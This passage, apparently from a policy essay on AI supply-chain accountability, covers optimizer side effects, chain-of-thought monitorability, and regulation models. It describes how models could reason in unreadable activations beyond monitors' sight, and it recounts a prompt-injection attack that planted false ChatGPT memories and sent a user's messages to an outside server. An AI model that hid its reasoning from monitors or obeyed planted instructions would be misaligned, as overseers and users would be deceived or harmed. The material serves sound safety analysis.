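The requirement still did some good. Most theorists wrote a statement even though they could have opted out. In the same survey, 16% of respondents had asked someone else for help, and some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking it made them do. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. People could use GPT-3 directly, so its developers had far more to write about than the inventors of an optimizer would.

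Ashurst and Nanayakkara and their colleagues studied what authors wrote in impact statements, so their findings can't show whether the statements prevented harm. The findings do suggest that many statements were thin because authors had to predict effects on society that they knew little about, and nobody could check their predictions.

Other people can check what researchers say under the duties to state failure modes and to warn users. If a group states that the output of its attention code differs from that of the trusted version by no more than a certain amount on a certain chip, another programmer can run both versions to check. The group then has a reason to be careful, because a false figure would embarrass it. Conferences could strengthen that reason by having someone rerun the comparison for a random sample of papers, and by dropping the requirement to speculate about distant uses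 of general methods.

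## How much a general component adds to capability and risk

A research group can make checkable statements about its component's safety only if the component has effects of its own. People who favor exempting component researchers from safety duties often assume that it has none, and that a better optimizer, like a better electric motor, only lowers the cost of whatever it is used for.

The earlier formula for an optimizer made the same assumption. The optimizer increased every use of AI by a fraction g, so its net effect was gB − gH, where B is AI's total benefit and H its total harm. Suppose it also changes the harm done by each use, by a fraction h. The net effect becomes

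gB − gH − h(1 + g)H.

A neutral component has h = 0. Suppose instead that medical chatbots give 10,000 wrong doses a year, and a new optimizer increases their use by 10% but makes wrong doses 5% more frequent per use. The extra use adds 1,000 wrong doses, and the worse models add 5% of 11,000, or 550. The optimizer's inventors might have measured the 5% by comparing models trained with the old and new optimizers, but they couldn't have measured the 1,000, which depends on what other people build.

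### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure how much a new method improves training by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some result and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f, and the new method saves a fraction 1 − 1/f of the compute. The hypothetical optimizer that saves 40% therefore has a gain of 1.67.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used this measure to work out which inventions had made language models cheaper to train. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. They trained small models of both kinds and recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor, which they put at 1.9. The loss above that floor followed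 these curves:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

An LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067) ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to get within 3.4 of the floor. A Transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the LSTM needs 8.5/1.25 = 6.8 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9, probably because they used unrounded coefficients. The same calculation for getting within 2.5 of the floor gives a gain of about 25, and they report 29.

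The Transformer's advantage thus grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models and 352 at the scale of 2023 models. They put the total gain since the LSTM at a factor of 3,360 at the 2023 scale. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together with the switch to the Transformer, it accounts for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

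Most components contributed far less. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the researchers replaced one part at a time with an older version. AdamW had a gain of 1.67 over SGD, which simply follows the gradient. A newer way of representing word positions had a gain of 1.44, and changing the schedule for the size of training steps made less than a 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four newer parts gives a combined gain of 3.55, but the actual gain was only 1.33.

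The figures for 2023 are uncertain, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation extends to tens of thousands of times more compute. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The estimate of 3,360 is also well below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 for the same period.

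Estimates of the combined yearly gain from all advances also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a factor of 3 to 60. These totals don't show how much any one paper contributed.

If the Transformer's gain grows with scale, its inventors couldn't have measured its full effect in 2017. A university group with a new architecture has the same problem today, because a method that looks ordinary in a small experiment may matter a great deal in a run ten thousand times larger. The companies that can afford such runs also benefit most from the method.

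The attention method in the wrong-dose case, like FlashAttention, does essentially the same arithmetic in less time, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1. It makes training cheaper but, unlike a better optimizer, doesn't move a model below a compute threshold.

### How much a new optimizer saves

Inventors of optimizers often claim that their method trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten other optimizers with AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. It found that many of the claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the size of the training steps in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

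Against a well-tuned AdamW, no other optimizer had a gain above 1.4, and the gains of the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1 on the largest models. A gain of 1.1 means AdamW needs 110 billion tokens to match what Muon achieves with 100 billion, so Muon saves about 9% of the compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, as assumed earlier, a given capability would arrive about 25 days sooner, compared with more than four months for the hypothetical optimizer.

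Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) modified Muon to keep the overall size of each block of weights constant during training. This version kept a gain of 1.2 to 1.3 at 1.2 billion parameters, and the gain increased with longer training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a test on a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while processing twice as much text at each step.

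Other results are less favourable to Muon. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW by training time instead of tokens in small models, and AdamW did better on language. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time, although better code can reduce this share. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) reports that poor tuning had exaggerated the benefit of one Muon variant about tenfold, also in small models.

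*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai et al., 2026) found that the Muon optimizer's advantage over AdamW may not last after fine-tuning. When the original training used enough data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. Larger models reached this reversal with fewer tokens per parameter. A company that fine-tunes a general model for medicine might therefore see no benefit from the faster optimizer.

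A good new optimizer seems likely to make training 1.1 to 1.3 times as efficient, which would save between $9 million and $23 million on a $100 million training run. A company has good reason to adopt an optimizer that saves this much, but the saving is a weak reason to hold the inventors responsible for what people do with the model.

### What else an optimizer changes

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data about equally well, and the optimizer affects which set a network ends up with. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimizers partly for this effect, and not only for speed.

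In one experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, one pair at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. A network trained with Adam (AdamW's close relative) recognised only the last pair well by the end. A network trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how changing one weight affects others, still recognised some of the earlier digits. The researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to proof of a new method.

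In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) report a result that is closer to a safety fault. They added a bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed which digit it was. A network could learn to use either the handwriting or the pixel's position. The network trained with SGD relied more on the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. A medical model could make a similar mistake by recognising marks left by a hospital's scanner instead of signs of disease.

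Their explanation is that SGD learns the strongest pattern first, then weaker ones, whereas Muon learns strong and weak patterns at the same rate. Muon's behavior can also help. When the researchers made the pixel bright enough to become the strongest pattern, SGD did worse than Muon. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam resisted misleading clues better than SGD on six standard datasets. Whether an optimizer makes a model more or less reliable therefore depends partly on the training data, which the optimizer's inventors usually never see.

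Loss of privacy is another possible side effect. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tried to reconstruct training pictures from the weights of finished networks. The pictures were clearest from networks trained with Muon, coarser from those trained with SGD, and mostly unrecognisable from those trained with Adam. This would matter to a hospital that releases a model trained on patient records.

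However, the networks were small image classifiers, some trained on only 500 pictures, and SGD sometimes leaked as much as Muon or more. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) provides some related evidence from language models. In one experiment, models trained with Muon started to memorise meaningless text earlier than those trained with AdamW or SGD.

In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove unwanted knowledge from trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The choice of optimizer affected whether the knowledge came back after later changes, such as compressing the model to save memory. Less precise optimizers often removed it more durably. This is the best evidence that an optimizer can affect a safety measure in a language model, but it concerns the removal step, not the original training.

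None of these experiments shows that a different optimizer in the original training made a large commercial model less safe, or changed how often a chatbot gives wrong doses. The paired training runs suggested earlier could test this if both models in each pair reached the same average loss. Otherwise, a difference in their errors on rare facts might only show that one model was better trained.

### Reasoning that people can read

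New architectures can have a side effect that is visible in their design. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a medication chatbot writes that it is using the adult dose for a six-year-old, a pharmacist or a monitoring program can notice the mistake. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this kind of monitoring a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety.

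It is fragile partly because it depends on how the Transformer works. A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so to reason for longer, it has to write a token and read it back. An architecture that feeds its internal numbers, called activations, back into itself can continue reasoning without writing anything.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a way to measure how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of calculations a model can perform between two points that people can read. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a computer can add several pairs at once.

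A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps: it multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds them (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output does the same without applying the function, so it takes three steps.

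For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this gives 11,322 + 20 × 17 = 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. But if the model reasoned in activations for 100 rounds without writing anything readable, the depth would be roughly 100 times as large, or more than a million.

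They also released a program that calculates an upper limit on this depth within seconds. It needs only the model's design, so the inventors of an architecture can use it before anyone trains a model. This is an important exception to the rule that nobody can assess a component's effect on safety in advance. The exception doesn't apply to researchers who find a faster way to compute ordinary attention, because the depth depends on what a network computes, not how fast.

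A high depth shows only that hidden reasoning is possible. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that writes a block of text by repeatedly revising the whole block. The model passes activations as well as words from one revision to the next. If those activations are unreadable, the model's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

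But the researchers could replace the activations with a few likely words at each position without making the model perform worse. Many of these words were guesses at the final text. If the words count as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. In a separate test, monitors could work out about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

These results are reassuring, though the researchers were assessing a model made by their own employer, Google DeepMind. They warn that different training could make a similar model much harder to read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), however, predicts that models of this kind will reason much less legibly than models that write one token at a time, especially after heavy reinforcement learning.

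*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined small models that reason in their activations. When the models answered arithmetic problems correctly, the researchers could recover the expected steps 65% to 93% of the time. This worked less well when the answer was wrong, which is when a pharmacist would most need to see the reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) adds that steps people can decode from a model's activations may not be what produced its answer.

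Looped language models do hidden reasoning by passing information through the same layers several times before producing a token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the models' answers became less harmful as the number of passes increased, so hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more harmful. But according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), researchers have judged the safety of these models by their final answers. Such tests can't show whether a monitor would notice a model reasoning towards something harmful.

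### Memory that lasts

Designers of long-term memory also choose whether to store text or activations. Ordinary text doesn't increase the opaque serial depth. If the memory contains unreadable activations, a model can retrieve them, reason further and save the result for another conversation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the depth then has no fixed limit.

Readable memory is vulnerable in a different way, because outsiders may be able to write to it. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant false memories in ChatGPT through documents and web pages. A user asks the chatbot to read a page that contains an instruction to remember something, and the chatbot stores that information and retrieves it in later conversations. Rehberger also used a planted memory to send a user's later messages to an outside server, a route OpenAI has since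 closed.

If text from a web page plants a false note in a medication chatbot's memory that a patient's kidneys are healthy, it could lead to a wrong dose a month later, when nobody would think of the page. This risk follows from the memory's design. Its designers decide whether outside text can create a memory, whether each memory's source is recorded, and whether users can inspect and delete what the chatbot has saved. They can test all of this without medical knowledge. Rehberger has shown that such attacks are possible, but not how often they hurt people.

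Memory may also make people more dependent on a chatbot. Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI designed persistent memory and other features to foster psychological dependence. Seven more lawsuits filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025 make similar claims about memory. The plaintiffs treat memory as one part of a defective design, along with flattery and a humanlike manner, so a verdict in their favor might not show how much of the harm came from memory.

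Few experiments address this gap. A four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people, published by MIT and OpenAI researchers in 2025, varied the chatbot's voice and the kind of conversation, but not its memory. People may find it harder to leave a chatbot that remembers their troubles. Memory can also protect them, for example if the chatbot recalls a drug allergy or an earlier mention of suicide.

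The company that builds the chatbot decides what to store, for how long, and whether to bring up things a user confided in earlier conversations. The same memory software could serve a companion app or a system that orders office supplies. A duty to limit users' dependence therefore fits the application better than the memory component, unless the component's designers built it specifically to keep people talking.

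### Which side effects justify a duty

A duty to test or warn is easiest to justify when the side effect comes from the component itself and its designers can detect it without knowing the final product. Planted instructions in long-term memory meet both conditions. Anyone who releases memory software could reasonably be expected to test whether outside text can alter what the memory stores, and to tell integrators what they found.

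Architectures that move reasoning into activations also meet these criteria, but their link to actual harm is weaker. Their inventors can calculate the opaque serial depth in seconds, so publishing it would be a small burden. Once they have a trained model, they could also test whether a monitor can still follow its reasoning. The evidence doesn't support forbidding such architectures, because some seem to remain fairly readable.

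The evidence on optimizers supports shared tests but not yet a standard warning. Researchers have found that networks trained with different optimizers differ in how much they memorise and how much they rely on misleading clues. But most of these findings come from small networks, and which optimizer does better depends on the data. The case for a warning would be much stronger if large models showed the same differences.

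Faster code for ordinary attention has no known side effect of this kind. If it computes the right numbers, it lowers the computing bill for good and bad uses alike, and the researchers who wrote it have nothing specific to warn about except the conditions under which the numbers might be wrong.

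## Which layer can prevent harm, and what it knows

Even when a component is itself hazardous, someone else may be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. A pharmacist who checks every dose could catch an overdose whether it came from a planted memory, faulty attention code or a badly trained model. Whether the clinic should bear the whole duty depends on what each party's precautions cost, how much harm they prevent, and how much the party knows when it has to decide.

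### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore often place the loss on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider. Suppose a clinic could prevent a $10,000 injury with a $100 safety check, while the model developer would have to spend $5,000 to prevent it. If the clinic has to pay for the injury, it will find the check worth buying.

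In that example, either precaution would prevent the whole injury, so paying for both would be a waste. Most precautions remove only part of the harm, and then it can be worth having several. Suppose wrong doses from a medication chatbot would cause an expected $10 million of harm. The model developer can add a safeguard that costs $1 million and removes 60% of it. The deployer can add one that costs $0.5 million and removes half of whatever remains. The total cost, in millions of dollars, is then:

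- no safeguards: 10
- developer only: 1 + 4 = 5
- deployer only: 0.5 + 5 = 5.5
- both: 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5

If a court could make only one party responsible for preventing the harm, it would choose the developer, and society would lose the further $1.5 million that the deployer's safeguard would have saved.

Suppose the group that wrote the attention code can take a precaution that costs $0.5 million and removes 1% of the remaining $2 million, or $20,000. The total cost would rise to $3.98 million, so a regulator who looked only at this chatbot would be right to leave the group out.

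But the group has to repair its code only once. If a hundred such products use the code, the same $0.5 million repair saves 100 × $20,000 = $2 million. The repair pays for itself once 25 products share the code. General use makes it harder for the group to foresee how its code might hurt someone, but it also makes a single repair more valuable. Supporters of an exemption usually mention only the difficulty of foreseeing harm.

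The value of the repair also depends on how careful everyone else is. If neither the developer nor the deployer had a safeguard, the repair would remove 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per product, and five products would be enough to justify it. Upstream precautions are worth most when people downstream are careless, which the group usually can't observe.

The example assumes that each safeguard removes the same share of the harm whatever the others do, but safeguards often overlap. A pharmacist and a test of the model might both catch a tenfold overdose and both miss a slightly high one, in which case the second safeguard removes less harm than the example assumes. Other precautions work only in pairs. A list of the chips on which the attention code is unreliable prevents harm only if the chatbot company reads it, and the company can't avoid those chips without the list. So it makes little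 sense to ask whether the company or whoever supplies the list is the cheaper avoider.

The arithmetic also does not determine who should pay. The group would not receive any of the $2 million it saved, and if it had to pay the $0.5 million itself, it might stop publishing, much as suppliers of implant materials left their market.

In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as a question of which party is in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on the comparison. This makes knowledge part of the test, and every party in the wrong-dose case has trouble meeting it. The research group can correct its code but doesn't know how much the errors harm patients, while the clinic that sees those patients can't correct the code.

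### When a rule for applications lowers safety

A duty on one party can also change what the others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a "generalist" firm that builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" firm that adapts it for a use such as medicine.

First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either firm or both. The firms then agree on how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist builds the model and chooses how safe to make it. Finally, the specialist can make it safer before the product goes on sale. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

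In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The generalist raises it from 0 to a, and the specialist raises it from a to b. Their profits are

generalist: δrb − c₀a²

specialist: (1 − δ)rb − c₁(b − a)²

Here, r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Because costs are quadratic, the first improvements are cheap and later ones get steadily more expensive.

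Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without any rules, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than it would bring in. The final safety level is 0.5.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product already had. The generalist can now stop investing in safety and leave all of it to the specialist, which accepts because it still makes a tiny profit. The generalist's revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245, and it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend on safety. The final safety level drops from 0.5 to 0.49.

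With these numbers, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist does better by carrying on as before. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple version of the game, some floor reduces safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

The table applies their formulas to several rules, again with revenue split equally.

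| Rule | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

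When both firms must meet a minimum safety level, the product is twice as safe as without rules, and both firms earn more. A promise between them wouldn't have achieved this, because once the generalist had done its extra work, the specialist would have earned more by adding only its usual 0.25. The rules make the promise enforceable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

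A strict rule for the specialist alone produces just as much safety. The generalist then has to do some of the work, because otherwise the specialist would quit and the generalist would earn nothing. People who favour strict rules for applications can therefore accept the result, since it counts only against weak rules. But the strict rule leaves the specialist with no profit, and a real company in that position might well give up medical products.

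The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the specialist, if it spends enough, can make up for whatever safety work the generalist skips. A clinic can do this to some extent by hiring another pharmacist, but a chatbot company that only rents access to a model can't retrain it. If the specialist couldn't make up for the skipped work, it would have to abandon the deal, so the generalist couldn't cut back as far.

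The generalist also moves first, and the specialist has no other supplier. In a market with several good models, a chatbot company facing a safety floor could choose the safest one. Revenue also rises with safety, meaning customers notice safety and pay for it. If they didn't, neither firm would do any safety work without rules, so there would be none for a weak rule to reduce.

The exact shape of the cost curve seems to matter less. Laufer and colleagues expect almost the same proof to work for costs that rise more steeply. They also ran a version with three specialists in different fields, in which the firms chose both safety and performance. A rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe. None of this uses data from real companies, so it shows how a weak rule could backfire but is little evidence of how often one does.

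The game has no component researchers. A university group that gives its code away gets no share of the revenue, so it has no revenue-driven safety work to cut back, and the proof doesn't apply to it. A firm that sells attention code is more like the generalist, and the written agreements that the AI Act requires from paid suppliers might act as a floor for it.

### How far each party can see

Both firms in the game know exactly how safe the model is when it changes hands. By contrast, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe supply chains in which a company may know little about others only one or two steps away, and may not know they exist. This limit is called the "accountability horizon", which Cen and colleagues explain as companies' limited view beyond the partners they have contracts with.

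The way companies sell AI models further limits how much of the supply chain each company can see. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a provider that offers a model over the internet typically uses standard contracts, at least for smaller customers, charges by the number of requests, and makes few checks, if any, on who its customers are or what they intend to do. The customers may then resell the model's abilities under another name. Universities, for example, have bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. The suppliers and the data passing between them also keep changing, so a company that mapped its whole supply chain this year would have to do it again next year.

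This analysis describes how supply chains work but does not measure how much any company knows. Providers could also choose to find out more about their customers, whereas a research group whose code anyone can download cannot identify its users to ask them.

According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the supply chain can add its own standing instructions to a model but sees only the ones it wrote. The paper is mainly about bias, but the same problem could cause a chatbot to give a wrong dose. The model developer might tell the model to keep its answers short, while the chatbot company might tell it to ask for the patient's weight before giving a dose. Each instruction is sensible, but together they might lead the chatbot to skip the question.

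Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may not know about a risk that someone upstream created. The supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may be unaware of it too, or the risk may come from interactions between several suppliers' work. A duty to disclose deals with secrecy, and a duty to test deals with faults nobody has looked for. But no supplier can find a bad interaction by testing its own part, so someone also has to test the finished chatbot.

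### Somebody else's module

Engineers may also decide that preventing harm isn't their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

One of them, an academic, had devised a general method for optimizing machine-learning models. He thought its applications were endless, and his only worries about it were the ways people can already abuse machine learning. Another person working far upstream compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. He didn't see how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

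An engineer in the middle of the chain, who had built machine-translation demonstrations from existing parts, didn't take full responsibility for the framework because he hadn't written it. He expected the next engineer to know that translations can be biased, and he placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed the system. Further downstream, the technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers for him. But he also expected his company to vet its buyers, which the academic could hardly do.

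Widder and Nafus object that the academic overlooked his own contribution, since a better optimization method also makes harmful uses work better. That is true, but he could do little about it without also giving up the benefits. The translation engineer is a more convincing example because he could have measured the bias in his own demonstrations and knew better than anyone downstream how he had put them together.

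The interviews show how some engineers reason, but not how common such reasoning is. Widder and Nafus found people partly through existing contacts and referrals, and only one interviewee was a woman. Still, the engineers' reasoning somewhat resembles the generalist's in the game. Both do less because they expect the next party to act, though the engineers talked about the division of labour and the generalist seeks only profit.

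Dividing software into modules lets engineers build large systems, but it also keeps them from learning about the parts they don't work on. According to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it splits up the knowledge people would need to feel responsible. Widder and Nafus therefore doubt the value of checklists that assume an engineer can see and control the whole system. They would rather build on the working relationships engineers already have, or could have. For the university group, this might mean keeping in touch with the maintainers of the libraries that adopt its code, who know much more about its users.

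### What model developers disclose

Model developers could make the horizon less of a problem by publishing more about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their procedures for reporting misuse. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. This is still the latest edition, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* cited its 17-point fall as the current result in November 2026.

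The fall partly reflects a harder test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the index included Chinese companies for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Only seven companies agreed to submit a report on their practices, compared with 14 the year before.

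The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. They published many test results, but usually without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of them adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. So a chatbot company that reads about a model's high score on dosing questions can't tell whether the answers were in the model's training data.

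The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be better at getting information out of their suppliers, which would support the idea that application firms can pass safety demands up the supply chain. But three companies aren't much evidence, and all three prepared their own reports for the index, which tends to raise the score.

*MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, points out that when a model is poorly documented, whoever adopts it has to assess the risk. As with testing, it usually takes less work for the developer to do this once than for each adopter to repeat it.

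A developer could earn a perfect score without telling component researchers whether it used their code. The indicators cover a model's architecture, the models it was derived from and whether the developer releases its training code, but none directly covers which outside software libraries the developer used. The university group could read IBM's whole report and still not know whether the product contained the group's attention code.

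Disclosure laws have a similar weakness, according to *Model Maps* (2026). For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data, but not exactly where it came from or how they evaluated it. *Model Maps* proposes that the law require a record of what each model depends on, but accepts that developers may call their data sources trade secrets. The record could also list the versions of the attention code and the optimizer. These would normally reveal much less to a competitor than data sources would, and a developer could use them to check within minutes whether a newly reported bug affects its models.

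### Mapping the chain from outside

Cen and colleagues tried to work out who supplies whom from public documents. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google for each one, month by month, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. After they removed unclear entries and rarely mentioned names, their map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

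They checked a random sample of 50 relationships against the original documents. In 45 cases, every detail they checked was right. The map listed one completed deal as a proposal, and they couldn't check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

Among companies, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of the links. Google has the most links, with 1,345, followed by NVIDIA with 1,163. NVIDIA has the most organisations within two steps downstream, with 1,817. Links involving AI models are spread across 1,204 companies, but they are as concentrated as if about 28 companies had equal shares. For chips and computing power, the equivalent number is about 18, out of 740 companies.

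This concentration could make warnings easier, though it worries people who study market power. A research group that can't track down 10,000 users of its code could still tell NVIDIA, Google and a few other companies about a serious error, and rely on them to tell their customers. But those companies currently have little reason to pass on warnings about code they didn't write.

The map misses the use of free components because its links come from news stories, press releases and company blogs about business relationships, and a company that downloads free attention code doesn't announce it. The university group's code could be in half of the world's chatbots without the group appearing on the map. The map also covers large model developers and English-language sources best, and it leaves out private deals. Each link represents a reported relationship, whatever its size, so the totals don't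 show how badly a failure at one company would affect the others. The map is therefore more useful for finding companies that could spread a warning than for finding the products that need one.

### Who should fix an agent protocol?

A dispute in 2026 was about whether to repair shared software at the source or in each product that used it. The software was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. In one of its modes, an application starts a tool by running a command on the computer it runs on, and Anthropic's official software kits run whatever command the application gives them. If the application lets a stranger influence that command, for example through a settings page, the stranger can take control of the computer.

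In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported finding this weakness in many products built on the protocol. It wanted Anthropic to change the protocol's official software to make products built on it safe by default. Anthropic declined because it considered the behaviour expected and held that developers who use the kits are responsible for checking what goes into the command.

OX Security's main reason, as in the worked example, was that one change upstream would protect every product that adopted it. Leaving the problem to integrators means relying on thousands of developers, many with little knowledge of security, to make the same check without a mistake. Some of the affected projects patched their own products, but those patches don't protect other products.

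There is also a good case for Anthropic's position. The feature is meant to start programs, and the kit can't distinguish a legitimate command from an attack without information about what the application is for. A chatbot company knows that its product only needs to start one drug database, so it can block every other command. If Anthropic blocked commands for everyone, it would break some useful tools, and attackers might still misuse the commands that remained.

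Each party can therefore prevent some of the harm but can't easily prevent all of it. A reasonable division would be for the kit to refuse unfamiliar commands by default and for the developer to decide which ones to explicitly allow. Anthropic could provide this default without knowing anything about medicine, and the chatbot company would still be responsible for a careless choice.

Responsibility for fixing an error in attention code is easier to assign. The research group could correct it for everyone without breaking any legitimate use, except the occasional product tuned around the mistake. Integrators would still have to install the correction, which they can do only if they know they are using the code.
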